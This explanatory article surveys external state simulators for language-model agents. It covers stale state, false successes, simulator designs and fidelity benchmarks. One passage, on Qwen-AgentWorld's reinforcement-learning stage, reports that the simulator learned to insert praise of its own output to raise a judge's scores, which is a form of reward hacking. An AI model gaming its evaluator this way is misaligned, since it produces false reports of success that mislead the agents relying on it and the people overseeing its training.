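# External state simulators for language-model agents, and the risks of trusting them

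## What an external state simulator is and how an agent uses one

An external state simulator is a system outside an AI agent that predicts how an action would change the agent's surroundings, without carrying the action out. The agent is the same kind of language model that powers a chatbot, but it sits inside a program that treats some of its text as commands, runs them and feeds the results back in. This lets the model edit files, query a company's database or cancel a customer's order. Some of these actions are slow, expensive or impossible to undo, so it helps to have a prediction first.

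The simulator can be a disposable copy of the database, an ordinary program, or a second language model that writes out what the database would probably return. Many papers call it a world model.

### State, observation and transition

For an agent that handles orders for a small online shop, the *state* is everything in its surroundings that affects what happens next, including how many kettles are in stock, which orders are waiting, and whether the payment service is running. The agent never sees the whole state. When it sends a command, the shop's software shows it an *observation*, which is part of the state, such as a stock count of three. A *transition* is the change in state that an action causes.

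An action can change an environment's state without producing any output that shows the change. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of deleting a file called report.txt from a command line. The command may print nothing useful, but the file is gone, and the agent should get an error if it tries to read the file, perhaps many turns later. A simulator that only imitated the look of the output would correctly return a blank for the deletion, but could then invent contents for the file when the agent tried to read it.

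*Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica*, a 2026 paper, writes the process in two steps. Let $s_t$ be the state at turn $t$ and $a_t$ the action. The environment first moves to a new state and then gives off an observation of it:

$$s_{t+1} \sim \mathcal{T}(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t), \qquad o_{t+1} \sim \Omega(\cdot \mid s_{t+1})$$

The simulator has to approximate the probabilities of the possible observations $o_{t+1}$ without running $a_t$ in the *real environment*, the system in which actions have their actual effects. This is difficult largely because a language model acting as simulator usually cannot see the full state $s_t$ either, so it has to predict from whatever description it receives.

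An agent can look several steps ahead by appending the predicted observation to the history, adding another hypothetical action, and querying the simulator again. Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues (2026), in *False Prophets*, call the resulting chain a *rollout*. An early mistake in a rollout carries into every later step.

### The record, the prediction and the agent's own picture

A *state server* is a program outside the agent that records the current state and answers queries about it. Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) built a very simple one in *MicroVerse*. Twenty-five agents live on a 50-by-50 grid, and an environment server holds the grid's state, the clock and the rules for actions. Each agent requests an observation, which covers at most 25 of the 2,500 cells, and sends back one action. The server makes no decisions for the agents. If one misses the deadline, the server enters "wait"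 for it.

The business counterpart is the system of record, which *Anchor* (2026) defines as the authoritative database for an operational process. On the *MicroVerse* grid, the server's record is the truth because there is no separate world for it to describe. A warehouse database is authoritative by convention, since it describes physical stock that can differ from the record. *Context Lake* (2026) describes a returned item that the database counts as available until somebody finds that it is defective and the count drops from two to one. A state server can therefore be wrong about the world, though it is normally the best account of it that an agent can get.

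A simulator, by contrast, produces a state that might come about. *Memphis*, a test by Ahmed and Khalil (2026), has both a record and a simulator, clearly separated. It simulates a job in Cairo in which an agent directs two workers who assemble desk lamps. A server keeps the clock and the budget. A language model supplies most of the rest, including what the workers do, how the shops respond and how long a ride takes. The agent's messages reach that model only through the server. Other designs have no separate record. In *OccuBench* (2026), the language model that simulates the environment carries the state implicitly in its running conversation, with the help of written notes, such as a rule that the remaining inventory decreases after each booking.

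The agent's own picture of the state is in its *context*, the text the model receives at each turn, which includes its instructions, its earlier actions and their results. An agent cannot observe the true state directly, so it has to keep its own understanding of it, which *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) calls by its standard name, a belief state. In an ordinary agent, nothing updates the context when the world changes. In an example from *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026), an agent reads in a shop's files that free shipping starts at 100. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50 without the agent seeing the change. When asked about an order of 60, the agent answers that the order does not qualify.

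They also measured how often this happens under conditions that make it likely. They planted a false sentence in a file, let the agent read it, and then restored the correct sentence, leaving the false one only in the agent's context. The agents could have reopened the file at any time. Of 40 questions, three current models answered 15, 20 and 24 correctly; without the switch, each got all 40. Appending a line to say that the file had changed raised the scores only to 23, 26 and 31. Because the benchmark forces the change at the worst possible moment, these figures measure how agents handle stale text, not how often text goes stale in ordinary work.

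An agent can get the current state wrong even when its context contains all the necessary information. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-8B, on files that switch between locked and unlocked. The history announced every switch, so finding a file's current status took only counting. The model had to answer without reasoning first. On a scale (AUROC) where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, it scored 0.99 when the last written status still held and 0.28 when a later switch had made that status outdated. A score that far below 0.5 means the answers leaned toward the outdated status. Larger models that reason before answering may well do better, but the result is a warning against treating an agent's context as a database.

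An agent's beliefs about its current situation also differ from its beliefs about how the environment responds to actions. *EvoBelief* (2026) stores the two separately. The system erases the first after each attempt at a task and keeps the second. A prediction needs both, and either can be wrong while the other is right.

### Acting or simulating, turn by turn

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, set out the agent's loop in a simple form. At each turn the agent $A$ looks at the history $h_t$ and decides on an action and on where to apply it:

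$$(c_t, a_t) = A(h_t), \qquad c_t \in \{E, W\}$$

Here $E$ is the real environment and $W$ the simulator. A turn then runs like this:

1. The model receives the history and returns an action, say "reserve two kettles", together with a choice of $E$ or $W$.
2. If the choice is $W$, the simulator takes the current state and the action and returns a predicted next state. The real state stays as it was.
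3. If the choice is $E$, the real environment carries out the action, the state changes, and the environment returns the result.
4. Either way, the program appends the action and its result to the history.
5. After a real action, the program checks whether the new state meets the goal, and stops if it does. Otherwise the next turn begins, up to a fixed limit.

Each simulated step uses up a turn, so an agent that only simulates can reach the turn limit without taking a real action. A simulated success can't finish the task, because the goal check runs only after real actions. In this version, every simulator call starts from the actual current state, so two simulated actions in a row are alternatives from the same point. Simulating a sequence of actions (a rollout) would require the simulator to start from its own last prediction.

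Step 4 can cause confusion because the history holds real and predicted results side by side, and for a language model the history is simply text. In Qian and colleagues' algorithm, each entry includes the choice of $E$ or $W$. Their equations for the same steps omit this marker, so both kinds of entry have the same form, an action followed by a state. An agent whose history followed the equations could not reliably tell whether it had reserved a kettle or only imagined doing so. Even with the marker, the only difference may be one word, many turns back in a long context. Qian and colleagues describe agents having to reason across "mixed real and imagined experience", and most of the models they tested completed fewer tasks with a simulator available than without one.

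Programs alternated between acting and simulating long before language models. Sutton (1990), in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, described programs called Dyna that learn a navigation task by trial and error while also learning a model of the task, which they use to plan routes, "operating alternately on the world and on a learned forward model". His short overview, *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning and Reacting* (1991), already allowed for planning with "ofttimes incorrect world models". Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, replaced the environment during training. They taught neural networks to predict a compressed form of what a player of the video game VizDoom would see next, and trained a small controller to dodge fireballs entirely inside those predictions. The controller then worked in the actual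 game without further training. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces this result back to a design Schmidhuber published in 1990. In 2023 Shibo Hao and colleagues, whose work Qian and colleagues cite, used a language model as the simulator and let a planner search over the outcomes it described.

### Three kettles and two customers

The shop has three kettles in stock, and the agent has an order for two. Before reserving them, the agent tries the reservation in a simulator. Meanwhile, a second customer buys two kettles through the website.

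| Moment | Stock on the state server | Latest stock figure in the agent's history |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the stock | 3 | 3, observed |
| The agent simulates reserving two | 3 | 1, predicted |
| The second customer buys two | 1 | 1, predicted |
| The agent sends the real reservation for two | 1 | 1, observed, with a refusal |

The simulator predicted that the reservation would succeed and leave one kettle, but the reservation fails because only one kettle is left to reserve. This is a *false success*, in which the simulator predicts success for an action that fails when the agent executes it. The outcome would be worse if the shop's software did not check the stock when it updated the record. The record would drop to minus one, and the shop would have promised four kettles when it had only three.

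The simulator's rule was correct, since three minus two is one. Its starting state was also correct when the agent read it, but had gone *stale* by the time the agent acted. An exact copy of the shop's database would have led to the same mistake, because a copy taken before the second sale would still show three kettles after the original changed. Qian and colleagues avoided this problem in their game tasks by cloning the environment at the moment of each query, in games where nobody else was making moves. In a shop, other customers can buy stock between the query and the agent's action.

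The number one also appears twice in the table, for different reasons. If the agent rereads the stock just after the second sale, it finds one kettle, as predicted. If it has also lost track of which steps were simulated, it could wrongly conclude that its own reservation went through. It can't detect this mistake from the stock count alone, but the full state includes the list of reservations, where its order is missing.

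Stale information does not always cause harm. If the second customer had bought only one kettle, the record would still have changed without the agent's knowledge, and the prediction of one kettle left over would have been wrong. But the reservation would have succeeded, because it only requires that at least two kettles remain when it arrives. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* for agents that manage computer infrastructure. When an agent is about to promote a data snapshot, an audit note and a failed validation both change the snapshot's record, but only the failed validation makes the promotion unsafe.

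### Four uses, and what a wrong state does to each

An agent can plan by simulating several actions or sequences of actions and picking the one with the best predicted result. *BranchBench* (2026) gives an example similar to the shop, in which an agent decides which warehouse should fill each of a series of orders. The agent creates a branch of the database for each option and reduces the stock in that branch. If the starting stock is wrong, the agent finds the cheapest plan for stock levels the warehouses don't have.

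When an agent uses the simulator for checking, it has already chosen an action and simulates it before running it. If the simulated state is wrong, the check can let a harmful action through or block a harmless one. Imgrund and colleagues describe a clean-up script that deletes old build files from a folder whose location is stored in a system setting. The simulator assumes that the setting exists, as it would on the servers where such scripts usually run. On the agent's machine the setting is empty, so the script deletes the contents of a folder of system programs.

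An agent can be trained in a simulator, where a learning procedure strengthens whatever behaviour the simulator rewards. The Qwen Team, for instance, built *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a language model trained on more than ten million recorded interactions to simulate environments for other agents. If the simulator gets the state wrong, the agent learns wrong habits and carries them into real work. For example, an agent trained in a simulated shop where no other customer ever appears has no reason to learn to recheck the stock.

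In testing, the simulator determines what happens to the agent's work, so a wrong state makes the score an inaccurate measure of the agent's ability. *Memphis* counts only lamps delivered to the client. In an early trial the workers had 14 lamps ready, but the language model simulating the city required an internet connection to locate the client's address, so none of the lamps counted. Ahmed and Khalil report that the workers had no difficulty with the same address in a different trial.

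## Choosing what will hold or predict the state

A simulator can be wrong about the starting state or about the rules, and which mistake is more likely depends on how it was built. An *executable simulator* computes each transition by running code, either in a disposable copy of the environment or in a separate program. In a *language-model simulator*, a language model writes the predicted observation. Hybrids use code for part of the work and a model for the rest.

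### A disposable copy of the real environment

For the kettle shop, a copy means a second database and a second installation of the shop's software on an isolated machine. The agent makes its reservation there, reads the result and throws the copy away. The copy runs the same code, so nobody has to describe how the shop works. The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) notes that software behaves almost deterministically and that its failures leave traces such as error codes and timeouts. A copy that starts in the same state should therefore nearly always respond as the original would.

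Copies also allow deliberate damage without harm to the original. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text-based simulators, describes CLI-Gym, a system that creates new tasks for agents by running destructive commands on a healthy copy of a command-line machine.

A copy usually fails where it depends on outside systems. The shop can't duplicate the systems its payment provider and courier run. If the copy still calls the live payment service, a simulated order charges a real card. If a stand-in program replaces that service, that part of the prediction is only as accurate as the stand-in. A copy also becomes outdated as soon as somebody changes the original, as the second customer did in the kettle example.

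The cost of real execution is mostly in machines and set-up, but sometimes money isn't enough. *Qwen-AgentWorld* lists irreversible operations, proprietary systems, and systems with no public implementation as cases where real execution is infeasible.

### Code written for the purpose

A programmer can instead write a small shop program with a database table for stock and a function that subtracts the quantity ordered if enough kettles remain and otherwise rejects the order. A run takes almost no compute, and the same inputs always give the same result, so an error is easy to reproduce and fix.

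A language model can also write the program. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes WorldCoder, in which a model writes Python functions for the state, the effect of each action and the reward. The Python interpreter, rather than the model, then computes the transitions. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* gives two more examples. AutoWebWorld represents a website as a fixed set of states with programmed moves between them, and Code World Models turns the written rules of a game into a simulator that a planning program can search.

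The typical failure is a missing rule. Suppose the real shop keeps its last kettle for walk-in customers and nobody told the programmer. The simulator will then approve every online order for that kettle, and the mistake will show up only in a comparison with the real shop, not in repeated runs. Simulators of this kind are also limited to environments that somebody can specify as a program. *Qwen-AgentWorld* describes this as impractical for search engines, whose responses depend on the contents of the web.

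### A language model that writes the next observation

*Qwen-AgentWorld*, released in June 2026, is a language-model simulator in two sizes, with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters. Its prompt has up to five parts:

- The *task description* sets the job, such as predicting the exact output of a Linux terminal.
- The *action space* lists the commands or tools that the agent can use.
- The *initial state* describes the starting conditions, such as the installed packages, the free disk space and the current folder.
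- The *demonstrations* are sample actions with their results.
- The *simulation instruction* adds conditions for this run. In one example, the disk has only 2 GB free, so a large package must download normally and then fail while unpacking.

The initial state and the simulation instruction are optional. After the prompt comes the record of the session so far, and the model predicts the next observation from all of it:

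$$\hat{o}_{t+1} = f_\theta(c, o_{\le t}, a_{\le t})$$

Here $c$ is the prompt, $o_{\le t}$ and $a_{\le t}$ are the observations and actions up to the current turn, and $f_\theta$ is the model.

The model covers seven domains. Four are text-based: terminals, software engineering, web search, and calls to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to other software. The other three are Android phones, web browsers, and desktop operating systems, for which the model predicts a text description of the screen, including elements such as buttons and fields.

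Training had three stages. In the first, continual pre-training, the model learned to predict the text of recorded interactions and specialist material on subjects such as law, medicine and industrial control. Many tool responses just repeat the request, so the developers trained it to predict only 5% of the text in those responses, but all the text in responses that returned new information, such as file contents.

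In the second stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reason in writing before predicting. A general-purpose model made three attempts at each of 10,250 examples, a judge chose the best, and the developers discarded examples where even the best was poor. This left 7,094 examples.

The third stage was reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A language model scored each prediction on its format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality. For some examples, a program also checked whether the prediction was correct. In the combined score, the language model's rating counted nine times as much as the program's check.

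During this stage the simulator learned to insert praise for its own output, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", into its predicted observations. This raised its scores without improving the predictions. The developers responded with the program's checks, stricter instructions for the judge, and a filter that passed the judge only the predicted observation. An agent could not distinguish such praise from a report of success, so a judge that rewards it trains the simulator to produce false successes.

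This kind of simulator has broad coverage because it needs only a description, not a copy or a program, and an instruction can make it simulate a full disk or a failing service. It is less reliable than running the software, and even the best score on the team's own benchmark was below 59 out of 100. It can also take many steps to reach an answer that a real terminal gives with one short command. To predict how many bytes a file contained, the model counted the characters one by one in its reasoning, including line breaks, and reached the correct total of 53.

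Most of the computation goes into processing the history that precedes each prediction. A predicted observation is typically a few hundred to a few thousand tokens (the word fragments that models process), but the history often runs to tens of thousands and grows with every turn.

### Why a conversation is a poor place to keep state

The formula for *Qwen-AgentWorld* has no term for the state, so the model must infer the state again at each turn from the prompt and the history. This inference can fail even when the model has learned how the environment behaves.

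Some changes never appear in the text, like the silently deleted file in the previous section. Others appear once and are then hard to find. Long and colleagues describe an agent installing pandas, a Python package for data analysis. The real terminal installed pandas and two packages it requires. The extra packages needed depend on what the machine already has, which was shown on an earlier screen. A model that received the whole session in its prompt predicted that only pandas would be installed. Text can also drop out entirely, because every model has a maximum context length. The Qwen developers cut off fine-tuning examples at 256,000 tokens.

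A wrong prediction does more lasting damage, because it joins the history and later predictions build on it. Long and colleagues tested this in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. In one task, an agent had to put two tissue boxes on a coffee table and used a "put" command that the game does not support. The real game returns "Nothing happens", but the simulating model predicted that the box was on the table. It then let the agent pick up another box, although in the real game the agent was still holding the first, and finally output a success message.

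Each step followed sensibly from the one before, so the mistake wasn't visible in the conversation. Across 100 ALFWorld tasks, agents succeeded 97% of the time inside this simulator. When the researchers replayed the same actions in the real game, they succeeded 3% of the time. Agents that played the real game from the start succeeded 93% of the time.

### The Flux case study

In *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026) compared players that had an explicit state with language models working from text. They invented a two-player game called Flux, which starts with the numbers 2, 1, 3, 1, 2 in a row. On each turn, a player doubles or halves one number, rounding down, and a number that reaches zero disappears. One player, the Shrinker, wins if only one number remains. The other, the Amplifier, wins if the total exceeds 20. If neither has happened after 15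 moves, the Shrinker wins if fewer than three numbers remain, and otherwise the Amplifier wins.

A language model converted the written rules into a Python simulator. The researchers trained players in it by reinforcement learning, then matched them against GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro over 600 games. The trained players won 79.0% of the games and the language models won 11.3%. The researchers attribute the remaining 9.7% to invalid moves by the language models.

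The two groups differed in more than their access to the state. The trained players had practised for 30,000 games, while the language models had only read the rules. During a match the trained players could look up the value of each move in a table built during training, so they did not need to simulate anything. A fairer test would give the same language model the simulator as a tool, or give both groups the same practice.

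Lost state is also a doubtful explanation for some of the failures. The language models received the current row as a table on every turn. Alaswad and colleagues report that the models kept doubling large numbers as the total approached 20, and suggest that the models had failed to keep a running total. But a player could get the total by adding at most five numbers in the current row, so this looks more like poor calculation or planning. Lost state is a more plausible explanation for moves that named positions no longer in the row, because older, longer rows were still in the conversation.

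The baseline results weaken the case further. A hand-written rule that looked one move ahead without the simulator beat the trained Shrinker in all 1,000 games. The same kind of rule lost every game when it played Shrinker against the trained Amplifier, so the result depended heavily on who played which side. All three language models are also well behind current ones. Alaswad and colleagues call the experiment an illustration, not a general finding about language models, and it is weak evidence for how much an explicit state helps.

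### Code keeps the state and a model describes it

A hybrid can keep the facts away from the language model altogether. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Web World Models*, split the state into a part $S^\phi$ that code controls, such as inventories, positions and locked doors, and a part $S^\psi$ that a model writes, such as scenery and dialogue. The order of the updates matters:

$$S^\phi_{t+1} = f_{\text{code}}(S^\phi_t, a_t), \qquad S^\psi_{t+1} \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid S^\phi_{t+1})$$

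The code first works out what happened, and the model $\pi_\theta$ then describes the result. In the kettle shop, the code would refuse the reservation and the model would write the message to the customer. The model could not change the stock, even if it worded the refusal badly.

When the model does add something new, it has to fill in fixed fields. In a card game that Feng and colleagues built, a player can wish for a custom card. The model writes the card's name and description but has to select its effects from a list of codes that the game can already carry out. In another of their demonstrations, a galaxy of explorable planets, the program uses ready-made descriptions if the model is unavailable, so the galaxy keeps working.

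To avoid storing an endless world, the design derives a random seed from each location. A visitor who returns to a planet should then get the same planet and description. This works only while the model and its settings stay the same. It also needs care if visitors can change a place, because a description generated from the location alone would still include a forest after someone had cut it down.

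A form controls the structure of the model's answer but doesn't make it true. Feng and colleagues present a "desert-bloom" theme for a spot near Nairobi as a correct result of their travel atlas, although Nairobi is a green highland city. An agent that uses such a simulator should take its facts from the fields that code fills in and not rely on the model's prose for them.

The same division works for video. In *Code World Model* (2026), a coding agent writes and revises the code that updates the world, and a video model turns the result into pictures.

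### A model that works through a stored state

Someone still has to write the rules for a hybrid like Feng and colleagues'. Long and colleagues designed Trace2Env for cases where nobody can write them, because the original software is unavailable and only recordings of past sessions remain. A language model first turns the recordings into a "worldbook", which contains the possible actions, the kinds of facts to track, rules that seem to hold, and examples of real responses. For the terminal, 20 recorded sessions produced a worldbook with 15 actions and 29 state fields.

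During a simulation, the worldbook stays fixed and a separate store holds the state of the current session. Each of the agent's actions then goes through these steps:

1. The simulating model receives the action with a short briefing from the worldbook, the stored state and the session so far.
2. It can look up more through tools, with at most eight read-only requests, and try out changes on a copy of the state.
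3. It submits a list of changes to the state and an observation for the agent.
4. An ordinary program applies the changes to a copy and checks them. It rejects a change to a field that does not exist or can't change, for instance, or one that breaks a known constraint.
5. If the changes pass, the program saves them and sends the observation to the agent.

In the tissue-box task, Trace2Env correctly returned "Nothing happens" and kept the box in the agent's inventory. The agent checked what it was carrying, asked for help, found the right command and finished the task. Over the 100 tasks, agents succeeded 88% of the time in the simulator, and 85% of the action sequences also succeeded in the real game. The improvement was smaller in SciWorld, a game set in a science laboratory, where 60% of the sequences succeeded in the real game, compared with 45% with the plain prompted model.

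It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from storing the state. The worldbook also contained evidence about which commands ALFWorld accepts, which the plain prompted model lacked, and the multi-turn tests compared only the two complete systems. In single-step terminal tests, removing the stored state lowered the score by about one point out of 100, with a standard error of 0.8. But in those tests the model received the real history before each prediction, so it had little need for the stored state.

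A change can also pass every check and still be wrong. When the program rejects changes, by default it discards them but still sends the observation, so an agent could read that a file has moved while the stored state still has it in its old place. A stricter setting records a failure instead, which seems safer for anyone who will act on the prediction.

For each terminal prediction, the full system made five model calls at an estimated cost of 19 cents, while plain prompting made one call and cost about 4 cents. The full system took 38 seconds, compared with 26 for plain prompting.

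### One state for many participants

If several agents share an environment and each has its own simulator, the simulators' predictions can contradict each other. Online games solve this with a server that holds the single official state. *MASS* (Cai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a simulator that learns a game's rules from recorded play. In its version of Snake, with up to 1,024 players, a neural network takes the shared state and every player's actions and computes the next state once. The server gives that state a version number and sends it out, and each player's view comes from it.

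"Authoritative" here means only that everyone adopts the same version, whether or not it is accurate, so agreement between agents is not evidence that any of them is right. In a two-player test, the players' views never disagreed. In separate tests with two to eight players, the whole predicted state matched the real game 41.7% of the time after one step and never after 32 steps. The predicted positions of the snakes' heads were still 90.2% correct after 32 steps.

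Cai and colleagues also measured what happens when the server's updates stop arriving. A player's computer then runs the same network from the last update it received, using that player's moves and assuming that nobody else does anything. The player's own snake stayed in exactly the right place. The overlap between the predicted and actual objects in view, where 1 is a perfect match, fell to 0.815 after one missed update and 0.429 after eight. When the researchers supplied everyone's moves and the new food, the overlap stayed at 1 for all eight steps.

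The kettle order went wrong in the same way, because the agent's prediction left out the second customer. In *MASS*, the player's computer discards its own prediction as soon as a new official version arrives. An agent can do the same by rereading the record before it acts.

### Matching the simulator to the job

An irreversible action calls for a simulator whose rules have already matched the real system. For actions that are easy to undo, a less exact prediction that takes less effort may be enough, or the agent can act and look at the result.

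| Option | Before an irreversible action | Main cost | Coverage | If others can change the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disposable copy | Strongest choice, if the copy cannot reach live services | Machines, storage and set-up | Everything inside the copied system, but not outside services | Make a fresh copy just before acting, and expect it to go stale |
| Purpose-written code and database | Suitable where somebody has tested the rules against the real system | High to write, very low to run | Only the rules that somebody has programmed | Reload the current data before each run |
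| Language model alone | Weak grounds for going ahead; better for exploring options | Little set-up, but a long prompt for every prediction | Widest, including systems that nobody can copy | Put every outside change into the prompt, or the model will miss it |
| Code for the facts, model for the descriptions | As good as the code, if the agent ignores the prose | Writing the rules, plus model calls for text | Programmed facts, with open-ended descriptions | Update the facts first, then rewrite the descriptions |
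| Model with a stored state, as in Trace2Env | Better grounded than a model alone, but a wrong change can pass the checks | Building the worldbook, then about five model calls per prediction | Mainly behaviour that appears in the recordings | Refresh the stored state from the real system |
| Shared authoritative state, as in *MASS* | Depends on whether a learned model or the real system updates it | One update per step, plus sending it to everyone | The kinds of object that its designers defined | Designed for this; discard private predictions when a new version arrives |

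## Measuring how faithful a simulator is

A simulator's *fidelity* is how closely its predictions match what the real environment does. To measure it, a tester replays real events in the simulator and compares the results:

1. Record real transitions. For each one, save the state before the action, the action itself, the observation that came back and the state afterwards.
2. Put the simulator into the state that the real environment was in before the action.
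3. Give the simulator the action and collect its predicted observation, along with its predicted state if it keeps one.
4. Compare the prediction with the recording.

In the kettle shop, one recording might start with three kettles in stock and an order for two. The shop then sends a confirmation, reduces the stock to one, and adds a line to its list of reservations. A faithful simulator has to produce all three results from the same starting point.

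### Restoring the starting state

Without step 2, a difference in the data can look like an error in the simulator's rules. If the simulated shop has no kettles, it will reject the order, and the comparison will show a mistake even though the rule for reservations is correct.

In *MCP-Persona*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested simulated versions of 14 tools from Lark, a workplace messaging and calendar service, using recordings of 50 real calls, 25 that had succeeded and 25 that had failed. A call that invites a colleague to a meeting will fail in any simulator that has no record of the colleague. So before making each call, they worked out what the real account must have contained and loaded that into the simulator.

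Because the starting states matched, any remaining disagreement came from the rules. A language model had written the code for one simulator using a large collection of real calls and responses. This simulator correctly predicted whether a call to the real tools would succeed in 47 of the 50 cases (94%), with one false success and two false failures. A baseline that relied only on the tools' documentation was correct in 29 cases (58%), with 8 false successes and 13 false failures.

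Fifty calls to one service is a small test, so a simulator that scores 47 out of 50 could have a true accuracy from about 84% to 98%. The method also recovers only the facts that a recording implies, so a tester who controls the real system should save the state directly. And because every call starts from a correct state, the test can't detect the staleness that spoiled the kettle order.

The real system must also stay unchanged, because an update could make a correct prediction look wrong. Saban, Bannur and colleagues (2026) obtained the correct answers for *GlobeBench* by running each action in a fixed version of the software.

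### Deciding what counts as a match

The comparison can cover the observation, the state or both. Checking only the observation would miss the error if a simulator returned the right confirmation for the kettle order but left the stock at three. The agent would discover this only when it next read the stock, if at all.

The tester also needs a standard for when a prediction agrees with the real response. Exact match requires every character or field to be the same. It takes little compute and always gives the same result, but it rejects "Two kettles reserved" when the shop wrote "Reserved: 2 kettles". *How To Train Your World Model* (2026) instead uses text-similarity measures, which give partial credit but score "1 kettle left" and "7 kettles left" as nearly identical. A language model acting as judge can accept the rewording and reject the wrong number, if it detects the error. *How To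 Train Your World Model* also separately measures how much reward an agent earns with each simulator's help, because accuracy alone doesn't show whether a simulator is good enough for a decision.

A one-step test restores the real state or history before every prediction, so a mistake can't affect later predictions. In a rollout test, the simulator continues from its own predictions. One-step tests are better at locating a faulty rule, but only a rollout shows how much an error affects the predictions that follow.

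The score also depends on which transitions are tested. Agents spend many turns looking things up, and on those turns the simulator should predict no change to the state. A test that includes these turns as often as they naturally occur reflects ordinary use, but it can hide failures on the turns that do change the state. A set of deliberately hard cases, like the scripts that Imgrund and colleagues use, will usually give a lower score than ordinary use.

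### Accuracy on a single step

In *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (2024), Wang, Todd and colleagues made an early attempt to measure how accurately a language model simulates an environment. They tested GPT-4 on 2,954 transitions from short text games about everyday and scientific tasks. For each kind of action, they sampled up to ten transitions that changed the game's state and up to ten that did not. They gave GPT-4 the true current state as structured data, usually with the rules of the game, and asked it to predict the next state. Its accuracy on transitions that changed the state never exceeded 59.9%.

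GPT-4 had the most trouble with changes that the action caused only indirectly. For example, turning on a tap directly changes the tap's status, and the running water then fills the cup in the sink. When the researchers tested the two kinds of change separately, GPT-4 got at best 77.1% of the direct changes right and 49.7% of the indirect ones. It also made many errors on properties that required arithmetic, such as temperature.

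With rules written by people, asking GPT-4 for only the differences between the states, instead of the full new state, raised its accuracy on unchanging transitions from 63.5% to 73.9% but lowered it on changing transitions from 59.9% to 51.6%. Four of the researchers also tried the task on five games that were especially hard for GPT-4. They averaged 80%, compared with 49% for GPT-4 on the same sample.

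*From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models and also trained small ones as simulators. The models saw a real history and had to predict the next observation and whether the task was complete. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched exactly.

| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B after training |
|---|---|---|---|
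| ALFWorld (household chores) | 64.7% | 77.0% | 99.9% |
| SciWorld (science laboratory) | 56.8% | 73.1% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 17.7% | 49.1% | 70.6% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 58.8% | 56.7% | 79.1% |
| StableToolBench (calls to online tools) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 48.9% |

Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, was trained on 40,000 recorded sessions for each of the first three environments, 70,000 for WebShop, and 160,000 single calls for StableToolBench. Including three examples in the prompt helped a lot in the first three environments but not at all in WebShop or StableToolBench.

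Some of the improvement from training probably comes from learning each environment's wording, since exact match doesn't distinguish a factual error from a difference in phrasing. Li and colleagues treat the TextWorld figures as a lower bound for this reason. The models also received the full starting state in ALFWorld and SciWorld but not in the other environments, which may explain part of the gap between the two groups.

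### Right about the reply, wrong about the state

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do better when they don't have to work out the current state. The benchmark has 400 tool calls from 167 small software environments, such as a fund-management system. Each model received the complete state, the call and the tool's source code, and had to predict the tool's reply and list the changes to the state. The benchmark scored the reply and the changes separately by exact match.

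The seven models got the state right 99% to 100% of the time when a call changed nothing, but only 10% to 23% of the time when it changed something. Letting the models reason before they answered made little difference, with scores of 19% to 25% on calls that changed something. On a larger set of 1,300 calls, accuracy fell as the number of changes rose: 53% to 81% for one change, 22% to 39% for two, and 1% to 6% for five.

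The difficulty of predicting a call's effects depends on how varied the changes are, as well as how many there are. Six models correctly predicted all ten changes from a call that blocked ten consecutive dates in a booking calendar, because the same simple change repeats ten times. No model correctly predicted all five changes from a sign-in check, where each change was different.

Part of that failure was unavoidable, because the sign-in check records the current time, which no model can predict. One model identified all five fields but received no credit because its time was off by 34 seconds. Values that exist only once the code runs appear in 23% to 28% of the failures on calls with three or more changes, but they only partly explain the low scores. GPT-5.4 got 19% of those calls right, and counting every failure that involved such a value as correct would raise its score to about 42%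 at most.

The replies were much more accurate than the states. On calls that changed something, GLM-5 gave the exact reply 82% of the time and the correct state 21% of the time. On calls with three or more changes, four of the models each gave a perfect reply with 50% to 64% of their wrong states, so an agent would have had no sign of the error. On failed calls, by contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always got the state right but matched the reply only 15% of the time, mostly because it returned the error message without the structured record around it.

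### What an average score hides

DeepSeek-V3.2 predicted the state correctly in 32.5% of the *EnvSimBench* calls. A program that always predicted "no change" would have scored 25%, because a quarter of the calls left the state unchanged. If nine in ten calls had left it unchanged, DeepSeek-V3.2 would have scored about 91% with the same accuracy on each kind of call. An overall score therefore means little unless the tester also reports the proportion of calls that changed the state and the score on those calls.

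*GlobeBench*, from October 2026, shows the same pattern in more recent models. Its 1,632 items cover code, business software, games, science and dialogue, and in each one the model must predict the result of one action after a real history. GPT-6 Astra scored highest of 20 models, with 49.6%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 28.1%. Average accuracy across all the models was 43.5% when the action changed nothing, about 27% when it changed only things named in the action, and 5.1% when it also changed things not named there, as when cancelling an order puts its kettles back in stock.

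That last figure exaggerates the effect of indirect changes, because almost all of those items are long audits in which a single wrong value makes the whole answer wrong. Accuracy was also lower when the deciding event was more than 40 turns back (11.4%, compared with 42.3% for nearer events). But the difference disappeared when Saban and colleagues compared items built from the same template, so distance may not have been the cause.

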